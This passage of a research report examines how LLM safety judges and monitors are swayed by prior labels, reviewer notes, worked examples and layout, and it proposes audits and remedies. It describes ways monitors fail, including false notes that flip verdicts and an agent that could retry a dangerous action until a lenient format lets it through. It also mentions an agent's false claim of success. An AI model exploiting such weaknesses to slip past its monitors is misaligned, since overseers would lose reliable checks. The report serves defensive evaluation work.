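The researchers also used 441 marketing messages that people had classified as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign or prohibited. On the 222 messages that the original classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without the old label and 11.3% with it. On the other 219, the researchers supplied a wrong label, and 17 of GPT-4.1's 167 correct verdicts (10.2%) changed to match it. Showing GPT-4.1 an earlier label resembles a safety pipeline in which a small classifier passes its label to a larger judge.

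Shahriar and colleagues found a similar effect in code security. Telling eight models that an earlier analysis had marked the code "safe" or "vulnerable" shifted their verdicts. The average susceptibility was 23.5% on the study's measure. The labels changed how readily the models flagged code, but did not make them better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code.

### Worked examples and past cases

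Worked examples contain verdicts, and a judge may copy the proportion of each verdict as well as the reasoning. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested this in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* by having Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. The model judged the same 200 answers from each of two benchmarks while the set of four examples in its prompt varied. People had accepted 56.5% of the answers on one benchmark and 63.5% on the other.

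The judge accepted 86.0% and 83.0% when three of the four examples were acceptances, but 58.0% and 64.0% when three were rejections. The latter rates were almost the same as people's. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge was already biased towards accepting, so examples of acceptance strengthened the bias while examples of rejection only cancelled it.

The judge still made many mistakes when its acceptance rate was close to the human one. On the first benchmark, when most of its examples were rejections, it wrongly accepted 33 answers and wrongly rejected 30. When most were acceptances, it wrongly accepted 66 and wrongly rejected 7. The skewed examples mainly changed which kind of error the judge made. The total rose only from 63 to 73, and one of the balanced sets of examples led to 82.

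The one-sided result may not apply to other judges. It comes from one small model and one skewed set in each direction, and the set with mostly acceptances also contained a different mix of questions. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a strong effect in both directions. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 65 borderline requests for refunds and similar claims, each with a written policy and three past cases that were near-copies of the request. The model approved 46% of requests when the past cases showed no decision, 59% when all three showed an approval and 17% when all three showed a denial, so the denials had the larger effect.

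Yao and colleagues also changed the facts of the past cases. When these cases appeared without their decisions, the model approved 33% of requests if the cases deserved approval and 59% if they deserved denial. A request may look weaker next to strong ones, much as an earlier survey question can give respondents a standard of comparison. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 43 to 9 percentage points, while the effect of the facts fell only from 29 to 22. Adding an example of an obviously dangerous action could therefore make a judge stricter because of the example's label, but more lenient because other actions look safer by comparison. Nobody has yet separated these two effects for safety verdicts.

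### How far should an expert's note move a verdict?

Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a good judge should arguably give weight to an expert's view. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* offers a useful standard for judging whether they are.

 In this 2026 paper, deference counts as excessive when a model changes its answer by more than the evidence justifies. *BASIL* (2025) measures the excess by comparing a model's shift after hearing someone's opinion with the shift that Bayes' rule would give:

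odds of "unsafe" after the note = odds before × (chance of this note if unsafe / chance of this note if safe).

Suppose a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, whether the action is safe or unsafe, writes a note saying the backup deletion was unsafe. That note is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if the deletion was unsafe as if it was safe. For a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, the ratio is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3. The table shows the probability that the deletion was unsafe before and after each note.

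| Judge's own estimate | After a note from a 90% reliable reviewer | After a note from a 70% reliable reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (cannot tell) | 90% | 70% |
| 20% (probably safe) | 69% | 37% |
| 1% (has verified the facts) | 8% | 2% |

If a judge and a reviewer make their mistakes independently, the reviewer's note should reverse the judge's verdict only when the reviewer's reliability exceeds the judge's confidence. For example, a judge that has only skimmed the transcript and rates a deletion as probably safe should change its verdict after a more reliable reviewer's note calling it unsafe. If the judge has found the user's written permission and a second copy of the files, it should still answer "safe".

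The database migration case fails this test. The judge's confidence in success fell from 99% to 30%, which means the odds fell from 99 to about 0.43, a factor of 231. A drop that large would be justified only if the expert were right about 99.6% of the time. This calculation assumes the judge's stated confidence was accurate, which may be generous.

The objection is stronger for runs the judges could not check. The judges were right on only 70% to 76% of runs overall, so deferring to an expert who was right 90% of the time would have improved their accuracy on average. Nobody told them that the notes always contradicted them, or how reliable the expert was. The overall rate of changed verdicts therefore overstates how often the judges reasoned badly, and the cases of over-trust are better evidence of a fault. Once a judge has verified the facts, a note helps only if the reviewer noticed something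 the judge missed. The judge should look for that and keep its verdict if it finds nothing. A label from another copy of the same model deserves even less weight, because both copies may make the same mistake.

Telling a judge to ignore notes can stop it from correcting wrong verdicts as well as from overturning correct ones. When Brown and colleagues warned Sonnet 4.6 in that test that earlier reviews might be unreliable, it overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%. About a third of the corrections across the four judges had come from better investigation. In one, the note prompted the judge to find an archived copy of a blocked web page, which proved that the agent's claim was false. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' study, a warning protected GPT-4.1's accuracy on the marketing messages but did not reduce the effect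 of earlier scores on the one text where they tested this.

Liu and Gao had more success when they checked the claims separately. They first asked the model to compare each note with the code, then asked for a verdict in a later request that listed the claims the code contradicted. On 141 vulnerable functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. Qwen-plus gained 6 points, which could have been due to chance.

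## Which checks would catch these errors, and how well do they work?

A developer can test whether presentation affects a judge by changing the presentation and comparing the verdicts. Survey researchers have long done this with questionnaires, and most of their methods need only small changes to work on judges.

| Survey practice | Equivalent for a safety judge | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
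| Split ballot | Assign transcripts to formats at random, or give the judge every transcript in every format | Effects of layout, speaker labels or wording |
| Rotated order | Swap the replies, questions or answer options | Position bias and carry-over |
| Reversed questions | Ask "Was this unsafe?" and, in a separate request, "Was this safe?" | A pull towards "yes" or "no" |
| Pretesting | Try the prompt on difficult cases that experts have labelled | Ambiguous rules and unreadable answers |
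| Reporting several designs | Publish the harmful-response rate under each format | A headline figure that depends on one design |

Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, turned three survey techniques into a framework for testing models that label text. Three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, sorted 816 biomedical papers by whether their main contribution was a new finding, a technical advance or an interesting hypothesis. Li changed which letter stood for which answer, reordered the answers while each kept its letter, and asked which contributions were not the main one. Using both shuffles separates a preference for the letter "A" from a preference for the top of the list.

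Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, and the larger models were more stable. Some of these changes may not be due to bias. Some noise can remain even at the temperature of zero that Li used, and the reversed question is harder because the model has to pick the pair of contributions that does not apply.

Experts had classed 79% of the papers as new findings. In the rare categories, about half of the model's correct labels had low reliability under these tests. This result matters most for safety because unsafe actions are also rare in most agents' work. A monitor that catches ten planted actions may have caught several of them only because of the layout. Li also proposes a score for single labels, based on how far the model's probabilities are from random guessing. This score could help a developer choose transcripts for human review, but Kang's audit of question order found that a model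 can be almost certain of opposite answers in two formats.

### Repeating a verdict is not enough

In May 2026, the American Association for Public Opinion Research released a task force report on AI in surveys (AAPOR, 2026). *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) proposes four criteria for evaluating a model. Validity means that the model is doing the intended task. Performance is how well it does that task, by measures chosen in advance. Reliability is how consistent the results are when the same process runs again under the same conditions. Sensitivity is how much the results change after reasonable changes to the prompt, the input or the model.

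A judge's noise floor measures its reliability, and verdict flips after a content-preserving change measure its sensitivity. A judge can do well on one and badly on the other. Reiter and colleagues used the same four criteria in every task design, and their models reproduced their own labels much better within a single design than across designs.

Rothschild and colleagues recommend running several prompts, changing the decision rules and checking whether the conclusion holds. They add that different results are not always errors, because each design may express a slightly different version of the concept. That defence is weak when changing only a transcript's layout switches the verdict between "safe" and "unsafe", because one of the two verdicts must be wrong. The report offers guidance based on existing research and does not test whether teams that follow it get better results.

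### An audit in seven steps

The following procedure combines these recommendations with the methods from the experiments on judges.

1. List the presentation choices in use, including the layout of the record, speaker labels, order of questions, cuts, policy wording, answer format and the software that extracts the verdict.
2. Build equivalent versions of the choices most likely to matter.
3. Measure the noise floor in every format by giving the judge identical input at least three times, with caching blocked.
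4. Compare verdicts on the same transcripts across formats, count the flips in each direction and correct for noise.
5. Add pairs of transcripts for which the correct verdict does change.
6. Compare the verdicts with human labels separately within each format.
7. Report the lowest and highest harmful-response rates and error rates, along with the number of unreadable answers.

A short program can change the layout for step 2 without altering any words, but people should check any rewritten text. In the study by Weng and colleagues, annotators approved 97% of the policy rewrites meant to be equivalent on the first check. The team's public tool can run without annotators, using automatic checks such as the length of the rewrite and the presence of words like "safe" and "unsafe", but those checks would not detect a missing exception. An audit of one policy in four wordings requires people to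 read only four texts, so there is little reason to skip the human check.

The developer should also decide which formats to test and what error rates are acceptable before seeing any results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for labelling business texts with language models, warns that researchers can keep rewording a prompt until they get the result they want. A developer could similarly try ten formats and publish only the lowest harmful-response rate.

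### Why some verdicts must change

Without step 5, a judge that always answers "safe" would have a noise floor of zero and pass every format comparison. If 20 of 200 transcripts were unsafe, it would also be right 90% of the time.

The two backup sessions, one with the user's permission and one without, are a suitable test pair. Across many such pairs, the developer can calculate

response to content = share of verdicts that change when they should − share that change when they should not.

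A judge's score is the percentage of verdicts it changes among those it should change, minus the percentage it changes among those it should not. A judge that changes 90% of the first group and 3% of the second scores 87%. A judge that always answers "safe" scores 0 (0% − 0%), as does one that tosses a coin (50% − 50%). The developer still has to check the direction of the changes, because a judge that always gave the wrong verdict would also score well.

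Good pairs are harder to make for agents than for single replies. In the tool that Dev and colleagues built, one model plans a series of edits to an agent's transcript and another carries them out, so that the agent either breaks a rule or stops breaking it. They tested it on 16 transcripts in each direction from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks. A person had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts meant to add a violation, mainly because the safety training of GPT-4o, the model making the edits, interfered. Only 2 of the 16 meant to remove a violation needed correction.

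Three judges each gave the intended verdict on 14 of the 16 worsened transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 11. That difference is not statistically significant. Even if another judge was right on every transcript Claude got right, plus three more, the McNemar test would give p = 0.25.

### Human labels within each format

When a verdict flips between formats, we learn that format matters but not which format is better, so step 6 requires human labels. Changing the format without changing the content doesn't change the correct verdict, so people need to label each transcript only once, however many formats are tested. Their labels may also depend on presentation, as the experiment with hate speech labels showed. Rotating the formats among reviewers prevents one layout from influencing all the labels.

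The transcripts whose verdicts flipped between formats need labels, and so does a random sample of the rest. Labelling only the flipped ones would save time and show which format led to the right verdict on each, but it would miss every transcript that the judge got wrong in all formats.

The number of unsafe transcripts limits how precisely the audit can measure missed harm. If the judge misses 2 of 20, its false negative rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 32%. If it misses 10 of 100, the interval runs from about 5% to 18%. A sample that matched live traffic would contain very few unsafe transcripts, so the developer should add more and measure the false negative and false positive rates separately.

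### What an audit costs

An audit of 200 transcripts in four formats, with three repeats of each, takes 200 × 4 × 3 = 2,400 calls to the judge. The judge reads 48 million tokens if the transcripts average 20,000 tokens, and 1.2 billion if they average 500,000. Zhou and colleagues collected more than 20,000 verdicts for under $10, but they used short replies and mostly small models. Human time may cost more than the calls. At ten minutes per transcript, one person would need about 33 hours to label all 200.

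Weng and colleagues used eight calls per item, three with the original policy and one with each of five rewrites. With this design, the same 2,400 calls would cover 300 transcripts and more versions of the policy. But it measures noise only under the original policy, and the corrected flip rate also requires repeated calls with each rewrite.

Running more than three repeats changes the averages little. When Weng and colleagues doubled the repeats from three to six, the noise floors moved by at most 0.4 percentage points and the excess flip rates by at most 0.8. For yes-or-no labels, Camuffo and colleagues recommend many more calls, with three to five prompts, 20 repeats and two models, which comes to 24,000 to 40,000 calls for 200 transcripts. Most of those calls would be repeats, but in the tweet experiment by Reiter and colleagues, changing the task design shifted the share of offensive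 labels about 15 times as much as repeating a run did. Adding formats or transcripts is usually a better use of the same calls.

An audit that finds no flips can still miss a real effect. If a format truly flipped 1% of verdicts, the chance of seeing none in 300 transcripts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero flips in 300 is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, using the usual 95% standard. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of transcripts:

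| Transcripts with no flips | Flip rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Judging each transcript several times does not lower this limit much, because three verdicts on one transcript provide little information about other transcripts. A 1% flip rate may be harmless in a benchmark, but it would change 10,000 verdicts a day in a monitor that checks a million actions daily.

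Detecting an effect above the noise takes a larger sample than these limits suggest. Weng and colleagues calculated that 300 items would give a better than 85% chance of detecting an excess flip rate of 5%, while 200 items would give an 80% chance of detecting 7%. An audit of 200 transcripts is therefore good at finding large problems but can't reliably rule out small ones.

### Remedies with measured results

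Few remedies have been tested against a measured error. The table shows how six of them changed the share of correct verdicts that became wrong. In the last four tests, the judge had received a note contradicting its first verdict, so the table also shows how often a true note corrected a wrong verdict.

| Remedy | Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
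| Short instructions to grade only harmful content | GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% → 1.7% | Not applicable |
| Majority of three repeats | GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% → 18.2% | Not applicable |
| Warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
| Checklist that demands evidence for each requirement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
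| Second pass that overturns unsupported failing verdicts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

The content-only instructions have the best result. Zhou and colleagues tested them on harmful replies that began with a token refusal, the addition that had flipped the most verdicts. GPT-4o-mini's original instructions were already to ignore tone and to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe. The new instructions were shorter and covered only whether "specific, convincing, actionable harmful content" was present. Because several things changed at once, the test does not show which change helped.

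The flip rate counts only verdicts that were correct before the refusal was added, so a judge could also lower its rate by missing harm from the start. That does not explain the result here, because the judge first caught at least 286 of the 300 harmful replies. This count follows from the five flips making up 1.7% of the correct verdicts. The result still comes from one small model, so a developer would have to repeat the test with another judge.

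Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs of the same judge reduces random errors but makes consistent ones more frequent. If a format gives a judge a 20% chance of error on an item, the majority of three independent runs is wrong only about 10% of the time. If the chance of error is 90%, the majority is wrong about 97% of the time. A false claim that the material was for a university course flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts in a single run and 11.9% in all three repeats, so voting would have corrected few of these errors.

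### When should a judge distrust notes?

The warning tested by Brown and colleagues prevented most of the damage from false notes but also discarded more than half of the useful corrections. Whether that is a good trade depends on how reliable the notes are. Let a be the judge's accuracy without notes and r the share of notes that are right, and suppose that the judge and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Per note that contradicts a correct verdict, the warning saves 18 − 5 = 13 percentage points of errors. Per note that contradicts a wrong verdict, it gives up 30 − 12 = 18 points of corrections. The warning therefore improves accuracy if

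a × (1 − r) × 13 > (1 − a) × r × 18.

For a judge that is right 75% of the time, close to Sonnet's accuracy in the main experiment, the warning helps only if fewer than about 68% of the notes are right. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to about 87%. A team whose reviewers are usually right could make an average judge worse by telling it to ignore their notes. A team may still want the warning if an attacker can write notes, because the attacker would choose the cases where a note would do the most damage.

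The second pass kept nearly all the useful corrections but prevented few errors. It reviewed only failing verdicts, so it could not catch errors caused by notes that falsely claimed success. Brown and colleagues consider their figures optimistic because they wrote the warning and the guidance knowing what kind of note the judge would receive.

### New conversations and reminders

There is good evidence that judging an action in a new conversation works against one specific error. In the coding test by Khullar and colleagues, ratings in a new conversation separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), while ratings in the original conversation were less accurate. This check takes more computation because the developer can't reuse what was stored, but it needs no new model or training.

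This remedy removes the format that makes a judge lenient towards its own work. It does not fix misleading notes, missing evidence or a badly worded policy. It also puts the record into a quoted layout, which needs its own audit. A developer who keeps the cheaper follow-up question should include in the audit actions that the judge has just produced itself, because recorded actions from other models often fail to show the bias.

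The evidence for reminders is weaker, because they helped Martin and Roger's monitors only with obvious dangerous actions and may have caused more false alarms. Before adopting them, a developer should test them on harmless transcripts of the same length.

### Would a panel of different judges help?

Zhou and colleagues suggest using a panel of different judges but did not test one. Their figures allow a rough check on the harmful replies that GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Plus all judged correctly at first. The token refusal flipped 58 of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, but only one of Claude's and two of Qwen's. A majority verdict can flip only if at least two of the three judges flip, so the panel would have flipped on at most three of these replies.

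That would be a large improvement over GPT-4o-mini, but Claude alone would have flipped on at most one, with a third as many calls. A panel protects against a weakness only if most of its members don't share it, and a developer who has measured which judges have the weakness may already know which single judge to use. Panels make more sense when each judge has a different weakness.

Taking the majority verdict of several judges corrects more errors when the judges err on different items. If three judges each made independent errors on 10% of items, their majority would be wrong on 2.8%, compared with 10% if they always made the same errors. There is some evidence that judges do err on different items. When Weng and colleagues reworded their policy, the judges changed their verdicts on mostly different items. For every pair of judges, both changed their verdict on fewer than 20% of the items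 where at least one did. Random noise probably explains part of this, because random changes rarely coincide.

Camuffo and colleagues warn that different models can make the same mistakes, and choosing models from different companies is not a reliable way to avoid this. When six models repeatedly compared the same two business plans, the two from OpenAI agreed 90% of the time and the two from Anthropic only 35%. One pair of plans is far too little evidence to describe these companies' models in general, but it does show that a developer using a panel of models has to measure how much their errors overlap.

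### What can the judge's reasons reveal?

A reviewer or another model could read the judge's explanation to catch verdicts that contradict it. Brown and colleagues classified harmful changes by Claude judges, and in most of them the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. In early tests on AgentHarm, Dev and colleagues also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning often did not match its score, so they used Claude Opus 4.5 on that benchmark instead.

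A judge's consistent explanation is weak evidence that its verdict is sound. In earlier experiments, judges changed their choices to fit made-up author labels but rarely mentioned the labels, and GPT-5 gave plausible reasons for two contradictory verdicts on the same reply. Comparing verdicts across formats would reveal both errors, even if the judges gave no reasons.

### What randomising the format does

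A developer could also pick a format at random for each transcript. Suppose a judge reports a harmful-response rate of 10%, 14%, 18% or 22%, depending on which of four formats it receives. A developer who uses only one format sees one of these figures and can't tell that the other formats would give different ones. With random assignment, the overall rate is about 16%, and the developer can compare the four groups to see how much the rate depends on format.

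Averaging the judge's results across the four formats does not establish the true rate of harmful replies. If 10% of the replies are truly harmful, one format gave the correct rate, and averaging it with the other three made the estimate worse. If the true rate is 25%, all four formats gave rates that are too low, and so is their average. Finding the true rate requires labels from a source other than the judge.

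Random assignment needs many transcripts. With 200, each format gets 50, and each group's rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the 4-point steps in this example. With 10,000, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. Small audits should therefore run the judge on every transcript in every format. A live product with heavy traffic can use random assignment to watch for problems without extra judge calls.

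Randomising the format has a serious drawback for a monitor that blocks actions. If one of four formats would let a dangerous action through, an agent that tried the action five times would have a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of getting that format at least once. Keeping the same format for a whole session would prevent this.

### The Judge Reliability Harness and Judge Cards

Two public tools cover different parts of the audit. The Judge Reliability Harness, from Dev and colleagues, changes the text the judge assesses. The Judge Card, from Weng and colleagues, is a template for reporting how a judge reacts when the policy changes.

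| | Judge Reliability Harness | Judge Card |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Open-source testing software | Reporting template, with code for the tests |
| Changes that should not matter | Layout, paraphrase and length of a reply | Equivalent rewrites of the policy |
| Changes that should matter | Replies and agent transcripts edited to reverse the label | A lenient policy in place of a strict one |
| Noise | A separate test with repeated items | Subtracted from the flip rate |
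| Result | Share of verdicts that match the expected label | Score from 0 to 1, with three components |

The harness is more useful for building tests. It reads logs from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, and lets a person accept, edit or reject each altered item. Its main result is harder to interpret, because it combines verdicts that flipped after the alteration with mistakes the judge was already making. Most tests in the published trial had ten items. Eight tests of that size take only 80 calls, but ten items are too few to rule out a high failure rate.

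The Judge Card controls noise better and records details that affect the result, including the model version, number of repeats, rule for extracting verdicts and audit date. Its overall score is less useful, since a single flip can dominate it when a judge is otherwise very stable. A developer would learn more from a card that listed the corrected flip rate and both error rates for each format.

Neither tool tests how the verdict changes when the record appears as chat turns or quoted text, when the questions are reordered, when software cuts the transcript, or when a reviewer's note is included. A developer would have to write those tests separately. The results also go out of date when a provider changes the model. Rothschild and colleagues recommend rerunning the same reference set periodically, and Camuffo and colleagues advise doing so before and after each version change. For the audit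 described here, rerunning 200 transcripts in four formats takes 800 calls and no new human labels.
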